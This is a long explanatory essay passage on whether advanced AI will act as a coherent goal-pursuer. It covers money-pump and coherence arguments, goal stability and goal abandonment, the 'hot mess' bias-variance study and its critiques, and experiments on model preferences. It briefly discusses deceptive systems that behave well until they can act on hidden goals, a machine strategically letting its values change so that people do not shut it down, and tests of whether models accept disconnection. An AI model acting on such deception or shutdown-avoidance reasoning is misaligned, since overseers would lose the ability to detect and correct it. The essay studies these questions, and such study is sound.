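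Variability between runs mainly harms whoever owns the system. If one run of a purchasing program values a part at $15 and another values it at $10, the owner may buy at $15 and sell at $10, even though each trade was acceptable by the valuation of the run that made it. In a similar example from Grace, a person refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but their AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday.

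A change of terminal goal can waste an agent's resources even if no trader exploits it. An agent that spends 50 coins on a greenhouse, loses interest in plants and then spends 20 coins to demolish it is 70 coins poorer and has no greenhouse. But an agent that finishes each project before its goals change may waste very little. A trader can profit repeatedly only if the agent's goals keep changing back.

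### Is any behaviour inconsistent?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that coherence arguments, of which the money pump is the best known, can't show that an AI will pursue goals, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is an action, we can define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

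Whatever the agent does then scores 1 at every step, and anything else would score less. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind. So does the agent that paid to trade its way from A back to A, which may have wanted to own A, C, B and A in that order. As Grace points out, an airline hasn't exploited a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

Shah still thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but this is a prediction about what people will do, and a theorem about preferences can't establish it.

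Grace replies that an agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs that produce it. It isn't enough that an observer can find a utility function that fits what the agent does. In one example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had for $5. The program might enjoy this sequence of purchases for its own sake. But if it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and weighs these differently each time it compares two offers, its own preferences give it a reason to change.

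Grace also compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy just spending time there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once it resolves the disagreement. Similarly, two agents that behave identically today may behave differently later if only one of them is in conflict.

On this account, coherence arguments make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. Grace describes three ways this could happen: an agent could reform itself, the process that creates agents could favour coherent ones, or coherent agents could outcompete the rest. The reformed agent would probably resemble the original but waste less. For example, an agent willing to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones could give fifteen blue balls for a red one and then trade it back for ten, losing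 five blue balls each time. Grace expects it to settle on a single rate, such as twelve, rather than start to prefer an elaborate sequence of swaps.

Reducing waste also tends to make an agent more goal-directed. Grace imagines two people who take turns driving and want to go to different places, and a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities. The company expands into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next. The drivers and the company both waste effort undoing earlier work, even though nobody is trying to exploit them.

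*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes this point precise for an agent that cares only about where it ends up. Suppose the agent can move freely between three rooms but always stays where it is. Staying in room 1 is best only if room 1 is at least as good as room 2, and staying in room 2 is best only if room 2 is at least as good as room 1. The same reasoning applies to room 3, so staying put is the best policy from every starting point only if all three rooms are equally good. If the agent prefers one of them, it sometimes ends up in a worse room than it could have reached, even without a trader exploiting it.

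The result no longer holds if intermediate steps can also have value, because the agent might then value standing still. It therefore answers Shah only for agents that care about distant outcomes. A commenter objected that the result depends mostly on this assumption. The criticism is fair because whether an AI cares about distant outcomes depends largely on how people train it. But developers want AI that can finish long projects, and a system that finishes them reliably has to act, during the project, as though it cares about the result. It need not care about anything that happens afterward.

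Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and mentions the Allais paradox as an example. In one version, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each, so no utility function over the amounts of money fits both choices.

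### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a different objection. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as proof that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if maximising expected utility. Thornley argues that none of these theorems proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximisation exactly when they satisfy four conditions, or *axioms*. It has nothing to do with losses or exploitation. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the general claim precisely and proves it false.

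Money pumps do involve losses, and Gustafsson argues that they can be used to defend every axiom. Thornley replies that these arguments need doubtful assumptions, especially when they concern completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. For example, a woman may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as she would prefer eleven dollars to ten. But she may well still have no preference even with the extra dollar. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a *preferential gap*.

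A trader could try to exploit the gap in her preferences. Suppose she owns the egg and 100 coins. She swaps the egg for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg, and then gives up the album and 1 coin to get the egg back. She now has the egg and 99 coins, which is worse than what she started with.

However, her preferences didn't force her to make either swap. She can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg with 100 coins, she refuses the egg with 99 and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what trades are coming, and she can work out what she would do later.

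One critic suggested a harder case, in which someone prefers A to B and B to C but has a preference gap between A and C. She might choose C over A, then pay 1 coin to move up to B and another to move up to A, which would leave her 2 coins poorer than if she had chosen A first. Thornley answers that if she foresees these trades, she will see that choosing C leads to A with 2 fewer coins, and will choose A at once. This answer depends on foresight, which real agents often lack. Thornley's rule also requires an agent to remember what it has turned down, which could be hard for an agent with little memory.

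Thornley's argument shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without having a utility function. Such an agent might look inconsistent, because whether it accepts the egg with 99 coins depends on what it turned down earlier. Internal conflict could produce an agent like this. Suppose one part of the agent prefers the egg and another prefers the album. If the agent swaps only when neither part objects, its swaps can never leave it with something that both parts think is worse. But gaps in an agent's preferences are not changes in its goals, since the woman can value both the egg and the album for their own sake all her life.

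### How an agent with changing goals might settle on one

The blogger nostalgebraist describes the usual picture of advanced AI as an agent with a *wrapper*, an outermost loop that directs all of the agent's reasoning and planning toward a fixed goal. Humans reason and plan very well without one. They use the same abilities for whatever they want at the time, and they became far more capable than other apes even though their goals kept changing. Nostalgebraist accepts that an agent with a wrapper would try to keep its goal, but this doesn't explain why evolution or training would produce a wrapper.

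Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, replied that an agent can want a stable goal before it has one. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the woman and the werewolf want very different things. The woman will want to chain up the werewolf or find a cure once she can. If neither can control the other, they may waste their resources, with the woman turning on a switch and the werewolf turning it off again. Both would do better if they merged into one agent with a compromise goal. At any given time, Alice can agree that her goals should be stable, even though the woman and the werewolf disagree about which goals to keep.

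A version of Grace's two drivers shows how much a compromise can gain. Suppose they are crossing a flat desert at 60 miles an hour, one wants to go east and the other north, and they take turns driving for an hour each. After ten hours they are 300 miles east and 300 miles north of their starting point. If they had driven north-east the whole time, they would have gone about 424 miles in each direction, which both drivers prefer. If one wanted to go east and the other west, the only thing a compromise could save is petrol.

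A compromise between goals also has to last. The woman can't hold the werewolf to a promise, and people have only limited control over what they will want next month. An AI that could edit its own goals might be able to make a compromise binding. But it could also use that ability to delete its other goals while one was in control, so that one goal might take over instead.

Bensinger's argument is most convincing when an agent's goals alternate predictably, and less so when they change because the agent has learned something. A woman of 30 may hope to have a better idea at 50 of what is worth doing, without knowing what that will be. She has no rival self to restrain, and fixing her present goals would frustrate that hope. If she has a settled standard for which changes to accept, such as allowing persuasion by good arguments but not by brainwashing, that standard is a higher-order objective.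 Her goals can then change without being inconsistent by that standard.

Many people would probably refuse a pill that made them maximise a single utility function for the rest of their lives. An AI with flexible values might refuse to make the same change to itself for similar reasons. But it could still build another agent with a fixed goal, so its refusal wouldn't guarantee that later systems are flexible too.

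### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to protect their goals, like the werewolf example, assumes that an agent judges the future by what it wants now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument is about means-rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) also defines instrumental rationality in terms of suitable means. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal.

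In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops painting. She doesn't neglect any goal on a day when she has it.

A critic in a forum discussion of the paper answered that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and must keep that goal to get one. Southan and colleagues reply that means-rationality allows agents to set themselves up to fail at goals they will no longer have when the failure happens. They accept that it normally forbids giving up the means one will need later, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself. On their view, it would be irrational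 for Marian to throw away tomorrow's paint but not to throw away her desire to use it. This exception is hard to justify, because throwing away either one leaves her without the blue wall she wants when she decides.

Other commenters said the argument describes an agent that doesn't judge the future by its present goal. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips today and then decides what to value tomorrow. It can keep valuing paperclips and make 10 more, start valuing cakes and make 10 of those, or start valuing pebbles, of which there are already 1,000.

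| Tomorrow's goal | Total by today's goal | Total by the goal held each day |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | **20** | 20 |
| Cakes | 10 | 20 |
| Pebbles | 10 | **1,010** |

If the agent judges both days by today's goal, it will keep valuing paperclips. If it judges each day by the goal it holds that day, it has no reason to prefer paperclips to cakes, but it has a strong reason to switch to pebbles. Such an agent would make its goals as easy as possible to achieve. Southan replied that the paper doesn't assume any such scoring rule or predict what an AI will do. It claims only that giving up a goal isn't instrumentally irrational.

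Part of the disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. One commenter argued that someone who tells her boss her goal is to finish a report, but doesn't want to finish it, doesn't really have that goal. If having a goal includes wanting it achieved, Marian has a reason to press the button. Southan defines a goal only as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and thinks an AI might have goals without humanlike desires.

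The argument also covers only irrationality at individual moments. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. A writer who puts off starting a book each morning might have a good enough reason every time and still be irrational over the year. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if she did nothing irrational on either.

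Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and is therefore usually rational. Southan also accepts that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons, such as caring about the future as people do. The timing argument is therefore weak evidence that an AI's goals will change.

Planning gives an agent a practical reason to keep its goals. To decide how much paint to buy for tomorrow, Marian has to judge tomorrow by some standard. If that standard is whether the wall ends up blue, the same reasoning favors pressing the button. An AI that plans long projects would have a similar reason to keep a goal until the project is finished, but the goal could end there.

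An agent may also give up its original goal because doing so helps achieve it. Suppose people will switch off any machine that cares only about paperclips. A machine that lets them make it care about human safety too may end up making more paperclips than one that refuses.

### When repair is worthwhile

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions under which an agent would repair its own preferences. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss has to be large enough to make repair a priority, and the loss has to motivate the agent to become consistent. The agent also has to be able to change its preferences.

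Detecting an inconsistency could take a lot of work. A thousand options make 499,500 pairs, and almost any pair the agent leaves unchecked could complete a circle of preferences. The agent may also have no list of its preferences, and would then have to infer them from its own choices.

Whether repair is worthwhile also depends on the agent's surroundings. Suppose an agent loses 3 coins each time it trades in a circle, and repairing its preferences would cost 200 coins in computation. If it completes the circle ten times a year, the repair will take nearly seven years to pay for itself. If automated traders lead it round ten times an hour, the repair will take less than seven hours. A cheap precaution, such as refusing to buy back anything it has just sold, might be better than either repairing the preferences or leaving them alone.

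In the coherence argument that AI Impacts reconstructs, advanced AI will become more coherent only until further improvement is no longer worthwhile. Some inconsistencies may therefore remain, but the AI will probably be coherent enough by then that humans can't anticipate them.

It is also unclear why an inconsistent agent should see the loss as a reason to change. The agent that paid 3 coins to go round the circle thought every swap was an improvement, so it might conclude that losing the coins was good. Grace doubts that a truly incoherent creature's own standards must make it want to reform, but guesses that they often do.

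Even if the agent wants to make its preferences consistent, they don't determine which one it should reverse. Reversing any one of the three would remove the cycle, but each reversal makes a different item its favourite. For instance, if it reverses its preference for C over A, its favourite becomes A, but if it reverses its preference for A over B, its favourite becomes B. We could therefore be confident that an AI will become consistent and still not know what it will want.

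#### Drives that survive repair

An agent that has settled on one goal still has limited time and memory, so it has reason to keep any drives that serve the goal well enough. Heylighen's example of shifting motivation was an animal that flees when a twig cracks. Suppose fleeing loses the animal 1 unit of food, and a predator's attack is as bad as losing 1,000 units. If a predator causes one crack in 50, ignoring a crack loses 20 units on average, so the animal does better to flee at once. If a predator causes one crack in 5,000, ignoring a crack loses 0.2 units on average, and fleeing every time is wasteful.

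If a consistent agent knew which forest was safe and could suppress the alarm with little effort, it would suppress it there and keep it in the dangerous forest. In the dangerous forest, it might behave exactly like an animal with several independent drives, so we can't tell from a sudden change of behaviour whether an agent's goals are inconsistent. A better test is whether the agent keeps obeying a drive after learning that the drive no longer serves its goal.

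Some drives might remain as goals after an agent makes itself consistent. If the agent values both food and novelty for their own sake, it could compromise by giving each a fixed weight, as Singh and colleagues did for their worm-eating agent. It could then still get bored if avoiding boredom was something it had decided to value.

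## Do more capable systems fail less consistently?

If capable agents have good reason to repair their inconsistencies, smarter agents should behave more consistently. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite. Under the "hot mess" theory, the more intelligent an agent is, the less well its behaviour fits a single goal.

The evidence was a small survey of scientists Sohl-Dickstein knew, all of whom had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 organisms, well-known people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence, which included how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single fixed utility function. None of the raters knew the hypothesis. Among living things, organisations and models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

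The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. It asked both whether an entity has a single goal and whether it undermines itself. A thermostat is easier to describe by a single goal than a large company is, but the company may still pursue its many aims efficiently. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that people may mistake a plan they don't understand for incoherence. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we can explain less of its behavior.

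### Splitting error into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, took measurements instead of relying on these opinions. They ran AI models many times on the same questions to find how much of their error was the same each time.

Suppose an archer's two arrows land 3 and 5 centimetres to the right of the bullseye. Their average position is 4 centimetres off, which is the archer's *bias*, and each arrow lands 1 centimetre from that average, so the *variance* is 1. The average squared distance from the bullseye is (9 + 25)/2 = 17, which is the sum of the two parts:

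error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by error. This archer scores 1/17, or about 0.06, because nearly all the error is consistent. An archer whose arrows land 4 centimetres to the left and 4 to the right has no bias and scores 1.

Error-incoherence can rise even when a system becomes less variable, as in this invented example.

| System | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
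|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 | **0.20** |
| Stronger | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.020 | **0.75** |

The stronger system has a fifth of the weaker system's error and a quarter less variance. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias has fallen by a larger proportion than its variance.

The main tests covered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and collected at least 30 samples for each question. In the science and general-knowledge tests, the 30 samples came from ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three runs for each. Some of the variance in those tests therefore comes from sensitivity to the prompt rather than differences between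 runs of the same prompt.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that the models reasoned about for longer and on software repairs that took more actions.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that these experiments are inconclusive. One complication is that models reason longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

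Even so, difficulty may explain both the length and the scattered answers, because a model that runs into trouble may write more and then guess. The researchers tested the effect of length more directly by raising the models' reasoning budgets. Accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning by itself therefore doesn't seem to make errors less consistent.

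The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, and the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Where the Qwen3 models' error-incoherence rose, their bias and variance both fell, but bias fell faster.

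Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million adjustable parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that models learn the right target before they learn to reach it reliably. However, these models always chose the most likely next symbol, so the same starting point always led to the same path. The variance was between 4,096 starting points, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a system repeats a task.

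### A ratio that rises with accuracy

Part of the pattern with size may come from the arithmetic. In the software tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each test of the code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, then

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

For a single test, error-incoherence (variance divided by error) equals the pass rate. A model that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9, and one that passes one time in ten scores 0.1, although both have a variance of 0.09.

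Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more extreme version of this problem in the multiple-choice tests. They made up sets of nine answers to a question with three options and scored them with the original study's code. A set with eight correct answers had an error-incoherence of 1.000, while a set with the same wrong answer eight times had 0.125. A set split evenly among the three options scored 0.940, making it less incoherent by this measure than the set that was nearly all correct.

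Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures. These included how often two answers to the same question disagreed and how often a model got wrong a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The results were the same for the science questions. This is strong evidence that the larger models in these families changed their answers less, even on hard questions.

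*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also found that larger Qwen3 models were more consistent, this time when the researchers reworded the questions. Long reasoning made the models more accurate and more consistent, though rewording still changed many answers.

The arithmetic is less of a problem for the finding that error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. Models are less accurate on questions that take longer reasoning, and lower accuracy by itself would tend to reduce error-incoherence.

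Faults in the tests can also distort the ratio. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems that Hägele and colleagues used. Of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, 59.4 per cent had material faults in their tests or descriptions. If a faulty test rejects a correct repair every time, the calculation counts the rejections as the model's bias.

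### Consistent errors and consistent goals

In February 2026 a blog post on the study presented its results as evidence about whether AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence has little to do with whether they will. Under this measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 is highly incoherent, even though both values are tiny.

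One of the researchers answered that the second model would still be safer than one with consistent errors, because if it pursued a goal its developers hadn't trained it to pursue, it would not pursue the same one in every copy or for long. But the ratio alone doesn't show this. If the model picked a different goal at random in each run and then pursued it steadily, the average over many runs could have no bias. A member of the team acknowledged that the study had not examined whether a model's errors are consistent within a run.

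The critic also objected that the study leaves out deceptive systems, which behave well until they have a chance to achieve their goals. The researcher replied that such a system would show up as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want. But the bias would show up only if the tests included a situation in which the system acted on its goal. In every other test it would answer as well as it could, and its few mistakes could be random.

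Another objection was that AI companies are working hard to keep models on course through long tasks, so we should expect coherence to improve. The researcher answered that this work reduces total error without particularly targeting the split between bias and variance. This is a fair defence of the measure, but much of the critic's point still holds, because a model that completes long tasks more reliably is more coherent in the ordinary sense, however its remaining errors are split.

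The revised blog post on *The Hot Mess of AI* describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The paper's conference abstract calls this measure "incoherence", while the later text calls it "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues revised both the paper and the blog post after accepting that the word "coherence" had caused confusion.

Other experiments show why errors and goals need separate measurements. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on questions from a graduate economics exam, some with an irrelevant passage added. The passage made the models' reasoning worse but left their answers about as consistent as before. A model that makes the same error each time it is distracted has a bias, but we have no reason to think that answering wrongly is its goal.

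Answers can also conflict with one another in a repeatable way. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) reports that models' estimates for census areas and for the smaller areas inside them did not add up. In single runs, the discrepancy was between 12 and 19 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 16 or 17 per cent for Grok 4.7. To test whether random variation could explain this, the researchers simulated perfectly consistent models with the same amount of variation between runs. None of the 1,000 simulations produced a discrepancy as large as the one in the real models' averaged answers. Averaging more runs would therefore not make these estimates consistent.

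### Newer models

The models in the original study are now well out of date. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models ran web-research and customer-service tasks five times each. The researchers measured the consistency of the outcomes by averaging

(2p − 1)²

over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

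Consistency remained low even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be right, but a model that fails a task all five times also scores 1 on this measure, so a small model can look consistent because the task is far beyond it.

Vrdoljak and colleagues tested even newer models in October 2026 on 100 software tasks that experienced engineers wrote for the study. Each model tried each task five times, and partly correct work earned partial credit. The table gives the average score out of 100, the typical standard deviation between runs on the same task, and the median number of steps in a run.

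| Model | Score | Spread between runs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | **67.3** | 13.6 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | **7.3** | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 16.9 | 127 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 11.0 | 166 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | 10.9 | 137 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | 13.0 | 160 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 10.1 | 73 |

The two best models had statistically tied scores, but one varied almost twice as much as the other. The three weakest models varied more than one of these and less than the other, so neither the hot mess theory nor its opposite describes these results well. The two models that took the fewest steps also varied least, which fits the earlier finding about length, but seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

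Newer models seem much more consistent when a question has a clear answer. Graham and colleagues put 175 such questions, 20 times each, to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Another model then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. An even split between two positions scores 2, and a split of 19 to 1 scores 1.22. The models averaged 1.06. Graham and colleagues chose questions on which a contradiction would be hard to excuse, so a good result doesn't show that a model is coherent in general.

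### Does the variability help?

These studies do not show that run-to-run variability benefits the system or that training favoured it, so they give no evidence that it is a functional adaptation.

Some of the variation comes from the way computers do arithmetic. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word choice wherever a model allowed it, but the results still varied. They attribute this to sources such as rounding, which can change when a server handles other requests at the same time. This variation doesn't depend on anything in the task, so it doesn't support premise 1, which concerns motivation that shifts with context.

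Training can also produce inconsistency as a side effect. Graham and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained to write insecure code. Its answers amounted to about 2.4 incompatible positions per question, and when asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems had also fallen from 94 to 78 per cent. The training had not rewarded contradictions, and they brought the model no visible benefit.

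If variability helped a model answer questions, removing it should make the answers worse. Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while bias stayed the same, so variability only added to the error on these questions. For example, if bias² is 0.02 and variance is 0.08, averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error from 0.10 to 0.03.

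Variability can be useful to someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, but a user who can make only one attempt gains nothing from it. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' tests, counting only the best of five runs would raise Claude Fable 5.1's score from 46.5 to 66.7, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 63.7 to 71.4. The benefit goes to the person choosing among the runs, much as the benefit of preparing for different weather went to the lineage and not to the individual animal.

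Randomness can help a single agent in other settings. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses among the three moves at random, with equal probability, gives an opponent no pattern to exploit. But the player has the same goal in every round, so varying its moves is not evidence that its goals change.

### Accidents or the pursuit of a goal

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about mistakes in the goals that training rewards, because a model could learn the mistaken goals well and pursue them consistently.

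Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* accepts the measurements but denies that this conclusion follows for AI governance. One reason for doubt is that the study measured shares of error, while the danger depends on how much harm each failure does. If 990 scattered failures cost $1,000 each and 10 consistent ones cost $1 million each, the scattered ones make up 99 per cent of the failures but only 9 per cent of the damage.

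The inference also assumes that scattered failures are all of one kind. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that at least three mechanisms produce them, each with its own causes and remedies. For example, an AI plant operator that gets distracted needs different safeguards from one that keeps adopting new aims.

It is also unclear how small errors combine over a long task. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually builds up unless something corrects it. But a steady tendency to err in one direction builds up faster. For example, a system that should stay where it is would tend to drift east if each step took it one metre east with probability 0.6 or one metre west with probability 0.4.

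| Steps | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | **0.96** |
| 100 | 400 | 96 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 4,000,000 | 9,600 | **0.002** |

A single step looks almost random, but after 10,000 independent steps the system is very likely to be within 200 metres of a point two kilometres east of its starting point. In the real tasks, error-incoherence rose with length, so such a steady tendency probably did not dominate. Those tasks had correct answers for the models to find, and they were short compared with running a company or a power plant for a year.

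A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggested asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. A system with enough influence could be disastrous if people can't choose the outcome it produces, even if it has no single goal. Another reader gave the example of the US Congress, which ranked low for coherence in the 2023 survey. If Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would still seek money and power, because most of its members' competing aims require them.

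Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for something similar, describing an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90 per cent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9. If its capability rises to 100 while the coherent fraction falls to 50 per cent, its effectiveness still rises to 50.

Influence depends partly on coherence, though. A system that takes one-metre steps east or west with equal probability will typically be about 100 metres from its starting point after 10,000 steps, while one that always steps east will be 10 kilometres away. The first system would need steps 100 times as long to typically get as far, and neither it nor anyone else could choose the direction.

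## Do language models hold stable preferences and goals?

A model can make scattered errors and still have stable preferences and goals, so researchers have tried to measure these more directly. Some give models choices and check whether the answers are consistent with each other, and others give models a goal and test whether they keep pursuing it.

### Tasks that models choose and then have to do

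In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models from ten developers a choice between two tasks, then had each model work on the one it picked. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius, or writing 20 or 40 crossword clues. For the same amount of writing, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the work was tedious than when it was creative. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second result could be chance (p = 0.10).

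The models chose before they started, so although this looks like boredom, the experiment can't show whether their motivation fades during a task. A standing dislike of tedium is a stable preference, and an agent can have one without being inconsistent. The dislike also has no obvious use. Developers reward models for doing dull work, and Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives explain the result. The models may have learned the dislike from human writing, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no access to the models from before they were trained as assistants.

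In two other experiments, models chose between questions of ten types and between job tasks from nine industries. The researchers looked for circular choices among sets of three options. Choosing at random would produce circular choices in a quarter of these sets. More capable models tended to make fewer circular choices between questions (a correlation of −0.67).

Some of the circular choices came from *position bias*, a tendency to pick the option in a particular position, whether first or second. When models with a strong position bias were excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for job tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in the 13 remaining models. Wang and colleagues reply that circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is true, but the cause matters if we want to know whether a model has conflicting preferences. A model that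 always picks the first option hasn't compared the two tasks, so its choices don't come from a conflict between preferences.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found the same trend in what models say they prefer. The researchers asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, pooled the answers, and looked for utilities that would reproduce them.

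Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 2, a kayak 1 and a mug 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot over the kayak 84 per cent of the time, the kayak over the mug 84 per cent of the time, and the parrot over the mug 98 per cent of the time. If it chose the parrot over the mug only 60 per cent of the time, no averages and variances could fit all three results. A good fit is therefore evidence that a single ranking lies behind many separate answers.

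The fit improved as models got larger, and in the largest ones preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three options. The utilities also predicted some answers that models gave in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time, but far from always, so an agent that acted on these answers would often not maximise the fitted utilities.

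Pooling the two orders also hides position bias. A model that always picks the first option will choose each option in a pair 50 per cent of the time, so it looks indifferent between them when it is ignoring their content.

One kind of inconsistency may even increase as models get larger. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum later, and found that larger models' choices fit *hyperbolic discounting* more closely. In this pattern, also seen in people, a payment loses value quickly over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. For example, an agent might value a payment at its amount divided by (1 + 0.1 × months of delay).

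| Offer | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,200 three months later |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 today | **1,000** | 923 |
| $1,000 in a year | 455 | **480** |

Asked a year ahead, this agent plans to wait for the larger sum, but when the year is up, it takes the smaller one. The researchers didn't observe this reversal because they always offered the $1,000 immediately, but it follows from the best-fitting curve. Larger models may therefore be more consistent in which outcomes they prefer without being more consistent over time.

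### The same question in a different setting

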